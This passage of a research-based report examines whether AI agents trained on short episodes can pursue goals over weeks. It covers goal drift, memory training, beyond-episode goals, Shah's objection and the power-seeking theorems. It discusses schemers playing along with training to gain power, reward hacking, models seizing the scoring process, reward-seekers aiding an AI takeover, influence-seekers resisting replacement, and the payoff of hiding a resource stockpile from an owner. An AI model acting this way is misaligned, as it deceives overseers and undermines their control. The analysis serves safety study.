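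GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 would buy about 4% at the estimated human rate. METR calls the budget above which people are better value than an agent the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates. The contest is also only one task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with ten times the budget will get ten times as far.

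### Drifting goals and random errors

An agent can fail at a long task without changing its goal, so researchers have tested goal drift separately. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading environment and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with their growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text.

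These models are now old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current agents drift. The link between drift and patterns is still relevant to always-on agents. If the camping firm's agent has postponed backups on twenty busy nights, the next session may see this in the log and treat it as normal.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models err in a consistent direction or at random. They ran models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

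average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right reserve for the database move is $120. If an agent sets aside $100 in each of four trial runs, the mean squared error is 400 and all of it is bias, so the incoherence is 0. If it sets aside $100, $140, $100 and $140, the mean squared error is still 400, but the average is correct, so the error is all variance and the incoherence is 1. The owner could fix the first problem by adding $20 every time, but no fixed correction would help with the second.

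Across the tasks, models became less coherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but less coherent in several settings. This suggests that as tasks get longer, failures look less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That should make accidental stockpiling less likely, because a stockpile grows only if many actions push in the same direction.

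However, the measure compares separate runs. An agent that pursued one mistaken aim throughout one run and a different one throughout the next would count as incoherent, even though it was consistent within each run. A long-running deployment is also a single history in which later sessions read what earlier ones wrote, so a random error that gets into the notes can be repeated in every later session.

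### Does more memory keep an agent on course?

Chen and colleagues separate planning, which decides what to do, from memory, which supplies the information for that decision. Better memory may therefore not be enough to keep an agent on its goal, because the agent can have every relevant fact available and still choose badly. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a long task, a large context window and memory that lasts between sessions, because a system can have any one of these without the others.

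Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested extra memory in two agent systems for penetration testing, the authorized search for security weaknesses in computers. The newer system used Claude Opus 4.8 and started every model call in a fresh session. A database already kept the full record, but the planning model saw only part of it, including six recent observations and four recently closed tasks. The team added notes on everything the system had examined, which the planning model could consult before choosing its next step. The experiment thus compared two versions of an agent with persistent state, one of which could recall more of it.

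The newer system reached its objective in every run, with or without the notes. The table gives the averages for its three practice machines.

| Practice machine | Runs (without / with notes) | Planning decisions (without / with) | Cost per run (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 3 / 2 | 3.0 / 3.0 | $0.82 / $0.79 |
| Bob | 3 / 3 | 9.3 / 9.0 | $5.99 / $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | 3 / 3 | 9.0 / 6.3 | $3.60 / $3.04 |

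Lovelace and colleagues don't credit the notes with the drop from 9.0 to 6.3 decisions. Even without notes, the planner never repeated a task with the same objective, so there was no forgetting for the notes to prevent. Results also varied widely between runs. On Bob, the cost without notes ranged from $1.84 to $10.28.

Extra memory used more resources in some respects. On Metasploitable 2, the newer system's planner wrote about 18% more text per decision, although the cost in dollars didn't rise. An older system, which ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, needed an extra model call each cycle to update its notes. Its reasoning time per cycle rose from 99 to 287 seconds, with no gain in success or in the number of cycles. During development, the team found that the part of the newer system that carried out tasks sometimes used its limited turns to look things up instead of finishing them,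 so they gave only the planner access to the notes.

Failures in longer runs suggested a planning problem. The team reviewed three runs in which the older system got stuck, all without the added notes. In each, the transcript contained useful findings that the agent hadn't connected or acted on, though one run also showed clear forgetting. The team then gave Claude Opus 5 a longer task, again without the notes. In all three attempts, it used up its 60 decisions by dividing the same work into ever smaller pieces. It never repeated a task with an identical objective, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Nobody has yet run the longer task with the notes, which would be a fairer test of their value.

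Memory can help when it is organized around planning. *M-PLAN* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the milestones of past tasks, the lessons from them and whether each attempt succeeded. Before a new task, the system retrieves two successes and one failure and uses them to write a new list of milestones. The model carrying out the task gets a hint only when it runs into trouble. With Qwen3-32B, the system solved 52.8% of a set of formal planning problems, compared with 25.6% for the best of three rival memory and planning systems. In a simulated shop, its success rate was 56.5%, compared with 46.8% for the best rival.

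These benchmarks are much shorter than a month of maintenance, and the model is smaller and older than the current leading ones. M-PLAN also adds planning and hints to memory, so comparing it with rival systems doesn't show how much the stored experience contributes. The results still suggest that, for the camping firm, a note that "the database move took three hours" would be less useful for the next move than a list of the stages, the point where the last attempt went wrong and the test that would have caught the problem.

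### Which work supports weeks of coherent pursuit?

AI agents' success rates at OpenAI vary widely with the type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports rates of 79% for monitoring model training and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 29% for building environments for training and testing models and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring can go on for weeks, but an agent can do much of it as a series of short checks against a known standard, so it needs a reliable timer and a clear record more than a long plan.

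Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good decision from a bad one. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction, so models have probably had less practice at decisions whose value becomes clear only weeks later.

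OpenAI's researchers still see themselves as better than models at choosing promising directions. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said that people came up with all the main ideas and models helped carry them out. This may be changing, since one specialist in the earlier stage of training said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

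Agents can realistically keep to one goal for weeks today if the job divides into parts, tests catch mistakes soon, and a written record shows what remains. Software ports, routine maintenance and monitoring can meet these conditions. Running a small business with daily sales is less certain, because the strongest results come from simulations. There is no comparable evidence for open-ended research, or for any job in which the agent has to choose its own aims and wait a month to learn whether it succeeded. The camping firm could reasonably leave its agent to handle the invoices until the end of the season, but it would have little basis for letting the agent decide alone whether to replace the booking system.

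## How can short training produce long-range behaviour?

The camping firm's agent may look after the invoices for a whole season, although its model trained on episodes of perhaps forty minutes and nothing that happened after an episode could change that episode's score. Such an agent can still act over longer periods for several reasons. For example, a task list can supply a goal for next month, or the score for one training episode can depend on notes from an earlier one. Only one of the routes described below requires the model to have learned a goal that extends beyond its training.

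### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. This period can be much shorter than the training run but not longer. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, for example, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because consequences after 1 July can't affect any update to the model's weights.

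The period developers call an episode is often the same as the period over which training pushes a model to optimize results, since developers tend to reset everything between episodes, but the two can differ. For example, a language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and each prediction could be called an episode. According to Carlsmith, training still pushes the model to look further ahead, because the usual design of these models also rewards internal work that helps with later tokens.

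Even a correctly measured incentivized episode doesn't determine which goal the model learns. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within the ten minutes, or of getting as many coins as possible for all time. Both goals can earn the same score, so training may produce the second for an unrelated reason, perhaps because it is simpler. Carlsmith calls the second a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about outcomes after the incentivized episode. He compares training to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion.

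Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, instead defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, which need not match a single transcript. If developers score a model's work and then separately score its check of that work, one transcript contains two episodes. If they score the combined result of many transcripts, those transcripts form one episode. So an agent trained on the camping firm's nightly repairs would have one-night episodes if each night got its own score, and month-long episodes if the owner scored the whole month's maintenance at once.

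### A test of whether training rewards patience

To show how the two kinds of episode can differ in length, Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving 10 to the next day's agent. Always taking earns it 1 a day, while always giving earns it 10 a day from the second day on. But on any single day, taking earns 1 more than giving, whatever the agent did the day before. If the developers call each day an episode and the agent still learns to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

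*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports this kind of test with simple learning agents and smaller payoffs. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on its current action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
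| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms would produce cooperation in agents that had no incentive to plan ahead. In their experiment, defecting earns an agent ½ now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. They set the discount factor to zero, which should make an agent ignore the next step, and they didn't let it see its previous action.

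REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always produced agents that defected. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if a high reward followed it. Carlsmith explains that such an update credits today's action with today's reward, and gives no credit to the earlier behaviour that led to a good starting position. He wasn't sure this always holds, because an agent that doesn't know whether it cooperated yesterday may get a higher reward than it expected today, which might reinforce its cooperation. But Krueger and colleagues' agent didn't know this either and still learned to defect, so the effect is too weak to matter, at least in this simple setting.

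Population-based training often produced cooperation. This method trains many agents in parallel and, at set intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It ranks them by their reward on the interval's last step, when a steady cooperator gets 0 and a steady defector gets −½. An agent can get ½ only if it has just switched from cooperating to defecting. Selection therefore favours agents whose earlier behaviour raised their reward on the last step, even though each agent's own learning rule accounts only for the current step's reward. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

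Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. The first was that selection covers more than one step. When they replaced selection with an outer layer of REINFORCE that summed the reward over a chosen number of steps, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. The second was that cooperation tends to appear alongside good rewards, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too.

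The experimenters tested the correlation with Q-learning, which keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the average would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. In practice, cooperation mostly earns 0 during a cooperative streak, and defection mostly earns −½ during a streak of defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. The experimenters had given each agent a cooperative starting position and an artificial memory of a bad experience with defection. Without that start, Q-learning always led to defection.

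Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another agent collects the benefit of its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, although agents in small populations with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training had produced more accurate recommendations but also faster and larger changes in users' interests.

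The experiment shows that developers can accidentally lengthen the incentivized episode without changing the reward. It doesn't show how far ahead today's agents look. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a later post by the test's creators, points out that the test evaluates learning algorithms and is hard to apply to a finished language model. A tester would have to tell the model its goal, and the model might cooperate only because it is imitating the far-sighted people in its training text.

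### Memory that links training episodes

In Krueger and colleagues' test, an agent passes only its last action on to its future self. An agent with notes can pass on much more, and researchers have begun to train agents to do so. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a general move from hand-written rules for managing memory towards reinforcement learning.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model on groups of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and then starts again from the same position, with its reflections and earlier attempts in its context window. Their method, LaMer, values an action in the first attempt as

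G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃

where g₁ is the reward still to come in the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the rewards of the second and third. If success earns 1, a move that fails but leads to success on the second attempt gets credit of 0.6. Conventional training, which treats attempts as independent, would give it nothing. LaMer also trains the reflections themselves, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

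The trained model seems to have learned to use early attempts to gather information. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, it won 44.1% of games on the first attempt and 74.4% within three attempts, compared with 52.0% and 55.1% for the best conventionally trained model. A simulated online shop showed the same pattern. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, LaMer was slightly ahead on the first attempt as well, so learning across attempts doesn't always make the first attempt worse. Saving only the reflections worked better than saving full records of past attempts, with or without reflections. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar loop, in which the model chooses each action based on its reflections on all earlier episodes.

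In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep notes on long conversations divided into many more sessions. The model decided which notes to add, change or delete, and its reward depended on how well a second model could later answer questions from them. The researchers trained it in stages, on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. When they instead trained on 32 sessions from the start, the answers' score for overlap with the correct wording peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, and the share of necessary evidence missing from the notes rose from under 10% to over 70%. With the staged approach, the score settled at about 0.50.

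Training an agent with memory is difficult because memory "turns the agent's past actions into part of its future environment", as Yan and colleagues put it. Their method runs the same task several times and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. If one run deletes an important note in session 3, it may do badly in session 20 even if it behaves well there, so comparing its choices in that session with another run's is unfair. Yan and colleagues therefore also rerun single sessions several times from the same saved notes. They also penalise the agent when its notes grow beyond a set fraction of the conversation's length, and a moderate penalty gave better answers than none. Training across sessions can thus teach an agent to keep what will be useful without keeping more data than it needs.

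None of this requires the model to have goals that extend beyond the episode. In LaMer, the episode that training optimizes over is the whole group of attempts, and sacrificing the first attempt can be the best way to score well across the group. But training pushes the model to value later results, so its goals may well come to cover all the linked sessions.

These experiments show that developers can extend the incentivized episode across sessions, at least for narrow tasks and small models (about 3 to 8 billion parameters). LaMer's agents repeat a puzzle or a household chore, and the agents in *Memory-R2* take notes on conversations they can't influence. Neither kind of agent has resources to preserve, such as a budget or an access key.

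### Early reward for late benefits

Training is slow if it has to wait for each note to prove useful. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), which describes another system for writing memories, explains that a note from an early session may matter only when a question comes up much later, so there is no direct evidence of whether most notes are useful. If every note shares one final score, useless notes are rewarded after a success and good ones are penalised for mistakes made elsewhere. The system therefore rewards results that are visible sooner, such as whether a new fact can still be found in the store and whether irrelevant text got in. *MemBuilder* (2026) similarly tests the notes after each session with questions written for that session.

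Both systems use quick feedback to teach behaviour that should bring benefits later. Carlsmith describes a much more ambitious version. A company that wants a model to maximize its profit over the next year doesn't have time to train on many year-long attempts. Instead, someone could judge after a few hours whether the model's actions look likely to raise profits a year from now, and reward the model immediately on that basis. Although the judge's forecast would cover the year, the incentivized episode would still last only hours, because Carlsmith counts only consequences that have happened before the update.

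Such training might teach the model good habits, such as writing a test after every repair, without making it plan for next year. It might teach the model to please the judge. Or it might lead the model to care about the company's long-term profit, a beyond-episode goal that the developers intended. The training therefore doesn't have to change the model's goals, although the developers may hope it will.

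Carlsmith also sees a danger in the intended outcome. A judge who forecasts the results of an action sees less than one who waits for them. The judge may be able to tell that a plan will probably help the company over three years but not that it will also harm other people. Models with a good long-term goal and models with a bad one could then get the same reward.

### Skills and instructions

A model can also apply an ability learned on short tasks to longer ones. Training on forty-minute repairs might teach it to look for dependencies, make a backup before an irreversible step, and find out early what could block the work. These habits would also help with a database move four weeks away. Such training can widen the range of problems the model can handle without changing its goals.

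The closest evidence is that agents improved on unfamiliar tasks, which is different from acting over longer periods. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four kinds of simulated household chores and tested them on two others. Models trained with LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for conventionally trained models. LaMer also did better on harder versions of the puzzles, although results for both methods worsened as the puzzles grew.

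Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, studied something closer to an agent writing notes for its successors. They trained one model to watch another attempt tasks and then write instructions to help the second model with tasks it hadn't seen. The trained writer did better than an untrained one on most of the held-out task types, and its skill sometimes carried over to very different environments. A model can therefore learn, as a general skill, to write down lessons for later use. None of these results shows that a model trained for an hour can plan for a month.

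Training has to contribute even less when instructions supply the long-range goal. If an entry in the camping firm's task list reserves $120 for the database move, a model trained to follow instructions can leave the money alone without having any goal of its own for the 28th. If the owner deletes the entry, the agent may lose that part of its planning horizon.

Carlsmith thinks developers may come to rely on this route for long-term work, building agents out of trained models without directly training the whole agent on whether it achieves its users' long-term goals. In his view, such agents could still behave somewhat like schemers, his term for models that play along with training in order to gain power later. If a user gives an agent a year-long goal, extra resources could be useful to it during that year, just as they could if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

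### Goals without an end date

The gold-coin model represents the only route that requires a longer goal. Carlsmith thinks a model might learn such a goal because goals don't usually come with time limits. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn the goal of having the problem solved, with no five-minute limit. Making the model indifferent to later solutions would take extra work. Developers may not know how to do this, and may not want to if they hope to sell an agent that looks after long projects.

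The model may also measure time in different units from its developers. If a training task allows 100 clicks, the model might learn to get its results within 100 clicks. If the deployed agent makes five clicks a night, a goal that fitted within an afternoon of training would then cover twenty nights, even though the model had not changed. Carlsmith thinks his uncertainty about how models represent time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because training would have to limit goals specifically by calendar time.

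Training also works against long-range goals. If the mathematics model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score, and training would make that choice less likely. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the gold-coin model a few coins now or many after the episode ends, and training against the choice to wait. Even without a direct conflict, effort spent on the distant future does not raise the score.

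Carlsmith expects this correction to work best before a model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might take the coins now to protect its longer-term goal from further changes. Training might even lengthen a short-term goal, because the longer-term one motivates the model to perform well. But gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, works through small changes that each improve the score. Carlsmith thinks no tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him devote himself to the distant future, but he doesn't rule out that training could do something similar to a model.

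A model could also develop a longer-term goal by reflecting on a jumble of learned impulses and deciding what it "really" wants. Carlsmith is cautious about this as well, since reflective people often stick with short-term goals. His overall argument makes beyond-episode goals plausible, but he doesn't measure how often they arise.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence, doubts that training will produce such goals by default. He said this in a June 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

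Shah accepts that developers might accidentally train a model to deceive them, and says this may even be likely. But he expects reinforcement learning to cover periods of "a week or a month at most". A model trained this way would most naturally learn to look for ways to get a high score by the end of that period, including by reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developers didn't intend. It would have no obvious use for a plan to take over the world. World domination would be a useful step only for a model with an ambitious goal that extends much further into the future.

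He gives a similar answer to people who point to cheating that researchers have already seen in models. He thinks cheating for a score is evidence of wanting the score. Most reported examples of scheming also don't look to him like a competent system pursuing an ambitious bad goal. Some look like a model imitating the evil AI of science fiction, and in others it is debatable whether the model's goal was bad.

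Shah acknowledges that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out. He therefore considers ambitious long-term goals plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention, though he doesn't think anyone should expect them by default.

Carlsmith agrees with much of this. In earlier work, he argued that training for a month puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion than training for five minutes does. But he disagrees with Shah about the indirect effects of longer training. A model that trains on month-long tasks gets practice at thinking about distant consequences and predicting them, and it could use both skills to pursue a long-term goal. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about what happens over a month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than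 one trained to care about five minutes, though he admits that he can't justify it.

Shah's argument doesn't settle whether the goals models learn have time limits, which is where the two differ most. Shah's prediction follows if a model learns "get a high score by Friday", but if it learns "keep the website working", the length of training gives little reason to think it will stop pursuing that goal on Friday. Shah's case is stronger for models that have learned to seek the score itself, because a score is given at a particular time.

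### When a short-term goal meets a distant reward

Mallen considers models that seek reward on the current episode, whose planning horizon may depend on how long they think that episode lasts in deployment. A model that expects a score after building a single training environment has little time to do anything drastic. If it treats its entire deployment as one episode, a plan that takes months could be the best way to get a high score. Mallen says it is unclear how such a model will behave in deployment, where there may be no reward at all. It might act as if it were still in training.

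Suppose the camping firm's agent runs on a reward-seeking model, and the owner reviews each night's work at the end of the quarter. If the model treats the review as its reward, it has to consider in July how its work will look in September. Its goal is still only to get a good review for that night's work, but its planning horizon is longer because the review comes later.

In a more speculative version, Mallen suggests that some reward-seeking models might help AI systems take over because they expect those systems to reward them afterwards. Such a model would have to care about reward for its present actions even if the reward came years later. It would also have to believe that a takeover was likely, that the systems in power would know what it had done, and that they would choose to reward it. Mallen mentions a related idea of Carlsmith's, in which a short-sighted model believes that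 it is already in a simulation run by an AI that has taken over and is rewarding models for having helped.

Mallen treats both as speculation and offers no experiments, though he does think an AI that had already won could deliver the reward using few of its resources. For a case where one model monitors another, he suggests that developers might delete the monitor's transcripts so that nobody could later reward it for letting an attack through. A monitor might also not plan far enough ahead for such a reward to influence it. The scenario is a reason to doubt that reward-seeking always means a short planning horizon, but the ordinary case of a late review is much stronger evidence about what current agents will do.

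Mallen also describes influence-seekers, models that would give up reward to remain in use. Their goals cover roughly the period over which developers decide which model to deploy, which can be much longer than a training episode. If an influence-seeker's continued use is secure for the moment, a slight preference for longer-term influence may start to affect its choices more. Training can also produce goals shorter than an episode, as in a model that pursues only the reward credited to its current action. Shah's prediction is therefore one of several possible results of training for reward, and no one has directly measured how common each is.

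### Which routes the objection leaves untouched

Shah's objection concerns the goals a model develops. It has little bearing on cases where the long-term goal comes from outside the model or where training covers more than one session.

| Route | Does the model need a longer goal? | What Shah's objection changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and task lists | No | Nothing, because the user sets the goal and its deadline |
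| Planning skill that generalizes | No | Nothing, because the route concerns ability |
| Early reward for late benefits | No, though it may learn one | Little, because a judge's forecast can extend past a month |
| Memory between training episodes | No, though training favours later results | It limits the route to the period that training covers |
| A goal learned without a time limit | Yes | It makes this outcome less likely, without ruling it out |

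Shah's limit of a week or a month on memory training refers to how long developers can feasibly run a training attempt. Simulated time can pass faster than real time, as in *Vending-Bench 2*, where a single run covers a year of shopkeeping. A model trained in such a simulation could be scored within days and still learn to allow for consequences that are months away in the simulated world. Shah's objection doesn't settle whether this behaviour would generalize to a real shop.

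Most of the preparation that the camping firm might see would also be useful within a month. The invoice test helps at the next tax update, and the $120 reserve helps on the 28th. An agent that keeps the administrator key could use it again within days. A model that seeks a high score at the end of the month has as much reason to consider these steps as a model with a goal that has no time limit. Carlsmith adds that if such a model could gain control of the scoring process within the month, it would have a reason to try.

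An agent with a good goal can also have reason to prepare. Shah points out that well-aligned models will pursue instrumental goals too, because most such goals are "a good idea regardless of your goal". The owner's instruction to keep the website running all season gives the agent a reason to add spare capacity before the summer rush, if the expected benefit is worth the cost.

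## When do preparation and stockpiling pay?

Preparation is worthwhile when its total expected benefit in later sessions exceeds the effort and resources it takes now. That benefit depends on how long the deployment is likely to last, whether later sessions can use what the agent prepared, and how much the agent values their results. The same test applies to stockpiling, but a stockpile may be useful only once or never, so the chance of a shortage matters too. The calculations below use invented numbers for illustration.

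### The payoff from a useful note

Suppose the camping firm's agent could spend $10 of computing tonight on a guide to diagnosing page failures, and each later session that uses the guide would save $1. Call the cost c and the benefit per session b. Three other numbers determine whether the guide is worth writing:

- s is the chance that the deployment continues from one session to the next.
- w is the weight the agent gives to each further session compared with the one before. At w = 1, a dollar saved next year counts as much as a dollar saved tomorrow.
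- m is the chance that the record of the work, here the guide, is usable.

The effect of m depends on how notes fail. Suppose first that a lost note is lost for good, for example because a later session overwrites it. The guide then has to survive every step up to the session that needs it. With d = w × s × m, the next session contributes b × d, the one after that b × d², and so on. The whole series adds up to

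expected gain = b × d / (1 − d)

If w = 1, s = 0.99 and the guide has a 90% chance of surviving each step, d is 0.891 and the expected gain is about $8.20, so the guide isn't worth $10. If the chance of surviving each step rises to 95%, d is 0.9405 and the expected gain is about $15.80, which makes the guide worth $10.

Now suppose the guide stays in the agent's files, and each session independently has a chance m of finding it. A session that misses it loses $1, but the next session gets another chance. The formula becomes

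expected gain = b × m × ws / (1 − ws)

With m = 0.90, the gain is $89.10, almost eleven times the earlier gain at the same failure rate. The guide needs about a 92% chance of surviving each step if losses are permanent, but only about a 10% chance of being found if they aren't. A log outside the context window, like the one Anthropic keeps for its hosted agents, can therefore make preparation much more worthwhile even if the agent searches it badly.

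The other two numbers can also decide whether preparation pays. If the deployment has only a 90% chance of continuing after each session, it will last nine more sessions on average, and even a perfect note would save just $9. An agent that gives each further session 90% of the weight of the one before also has little to gain. With m still at 0.90, this weighting would cut the gain from $89.10 to about $7.40, and better storage couldn't make up the difference.

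A fixed end date also matters. With permanent losses and m = 0.95, the expected savings don't pass $10 until the 17th later session. If the owner plans to replace the agent in two weeks, the guide isn't worth writing.

### Assets that work without memory

The agent could instead spend the $10 on a script that the server runs every night to check the backups, which saves $1 of the model's time. No later session has to find the script or read anything about it, so m drops out of the formula:

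expected gain = b × ws / (1 − ws)

With the same values for w and s, this comes to $99. An agent with no memory could get the whole amount, because the scheduled script is an external asset that substitutes for memory. A private note that no later session can read would be worth nothing to the agent.

Other assets need more help. The invoice test works unaided if the firm's software runs it after every change, but if a session has to start it, the agent needs a reminder that it exists. An administrator key does nothing until a session uses it. If the software automatically connects the vault that holds the key, the key is more like the script, because the agent finds it ready to use each night.

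Scripts can also break. If each night brings a 2% chance that a website change permanently disables the script, the first formula applies again, with 0.98 in place of m. The gain falls from $99 to about $32.60, which is still more than three times the cost. A record of what the script does would help a later session repair it, or remove it if it starts to do harm.

An agent without memory may also fail to see that the script is worth writing, as with the invoice test in the first version of the camping firm's agent. The owner could give a reason to write it in the request, or the agent might find one in the code's history.

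### When a reserve pays for itself

Suppose the agent can buy $10 of prepaid computing time that the firm doesn't need at the moment. The first time computing runs short, the reserve saves the firm $20, and then it is gone. The chance of a shortage is 2% in each session. Storing the credit costs nothing, and the agent gives all sessions the same weight. Over n sessions, the expected net gain is

20 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) − 10

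The term in brackets is the chance of at least one shortage in n sessions. An agent planning for a single session would pay $10 to save an expected 40 cents. The expected saving reaches $9.94 after 34 sessions and $10.14 after 35, so the reserve is worth buying if the agent plans for at least 35 sessions, or five weeks for an agent that runs once a night. The reserve becomes worthwhile only because the agent takes more sessions into account, since its price and the agent's goal stay the same.

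If nobody knows when the deployment will end, the expected saving depends instead on the chance that each session is followed by another. The saving is about $13.30 at 99% but only about $5.50 at 95%. The reserve breaks even at just over 98%.

The arithmetic is the same for a granted reserve and a stockpile until the owner's reaction enters into it.

### Costs, caps and penalties

Small changes can delay the point at which the reserve pays, or mean that it never does.

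| Change to the example | When the reserve pays |
|---|---|
| None | From 35 sessions |
| Keeping it costs 10 cents a session | From 55 sessions |
| Keeping it costs 20 cents a session | Never |
| The credit expires after 30 sessions | Never |
| Buying it delays a repair worth $25 | Never |
| A one-in-four chance of a $30 penalty | From 103 sessions |
| A one-in-two chance of a $30 penalty | Never |

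Holding costs matter a lot because the average wait for a shortage is 50 sessions. At 20 cents a session, the agent would expect to pay $10 for storage on top of the $10 purchase, and together these equal the $20 saving. Computing credit may cost nothing to keep, but a rented machine costs money every day, so an agent has less reason to keep a spare machine.

A spending cap may reduce a stockpile without removing the reason for it. If the firm lets the agent set aside only $5, and half the reserve saves half as much, the purchase still pays from 35 sessions. It no longer pays if the smallest useful reserve costs more than the cap. A cap can also make the agent choose between the reserve and other spending. If taking the $10 from a fixed budget means an urgent repair worth $25 has to wait, the real cost of the reserve is $25, which is more than it can ever save.

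The penalties in the table assume that the agent keeps the reserve after the owner finds it. A more realistic penalty is that the owner switches the agent off. If hiding the reserve lowered the deployment's chance of continuing from 99% to 98% per session, the expected number of further sessions would fall from 99 to 49. An agent whose backup script saves $1 per session would lose about $50 of future savings for a reserve that can never net more than $10. Looking further ahead can therefore give an agent a reason not to stockpile without permission, if it expects the owner to notice.

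### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The reserve example assumes a particular kind of shortage. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked more generally whether, for most goals, an agent would do best by keeping its options open. Rohin Shah, a coauthor, doubts that training will produce ambitious long-term goals by default.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

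POWER(x) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(x) − R(x)]

V*(x) is the best return the agent can get starting from state x, and R(x) is the reward for being in x, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front, which contains the discount factor γ, converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

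The theorems work by swapping rewards between states. For example, a fork might have a left branch that leads to one final state and a right branch that leads to two. Whenever a set of rewards makes the left branch best, swapping the left state's reward with that of one of the right states makes the right branch best. So at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the right branch as the left, which is what "most" means in the theorems.

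One result holds at every discount factor γ, but only in environments with a strict symmetry, where the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. Foresight still affects how strong the tendency to prefer the larger set is. If each branch begins with a single state and the rewards are random, an agent with γ = 0 is equally likely to prefer either branch, regardless of what comes after the first state.

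The other main result requires less symmetry and concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state if they could stay in others instead, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is usually a single state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man player who will die immediately by going left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

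Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

Their appendix shows that seeking power can be the worse choice for most goals. In one small environment, the first route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second route is best for two-thirds of random reward functions. The first route keeps three final states within reach, but the second leads more directly to two of them, and an agent that wants one of those two has no use for the third. Similarly, if the camping firm's agent knows that the database move is the only large expense this season, it can save for the move and needs no general reserve.

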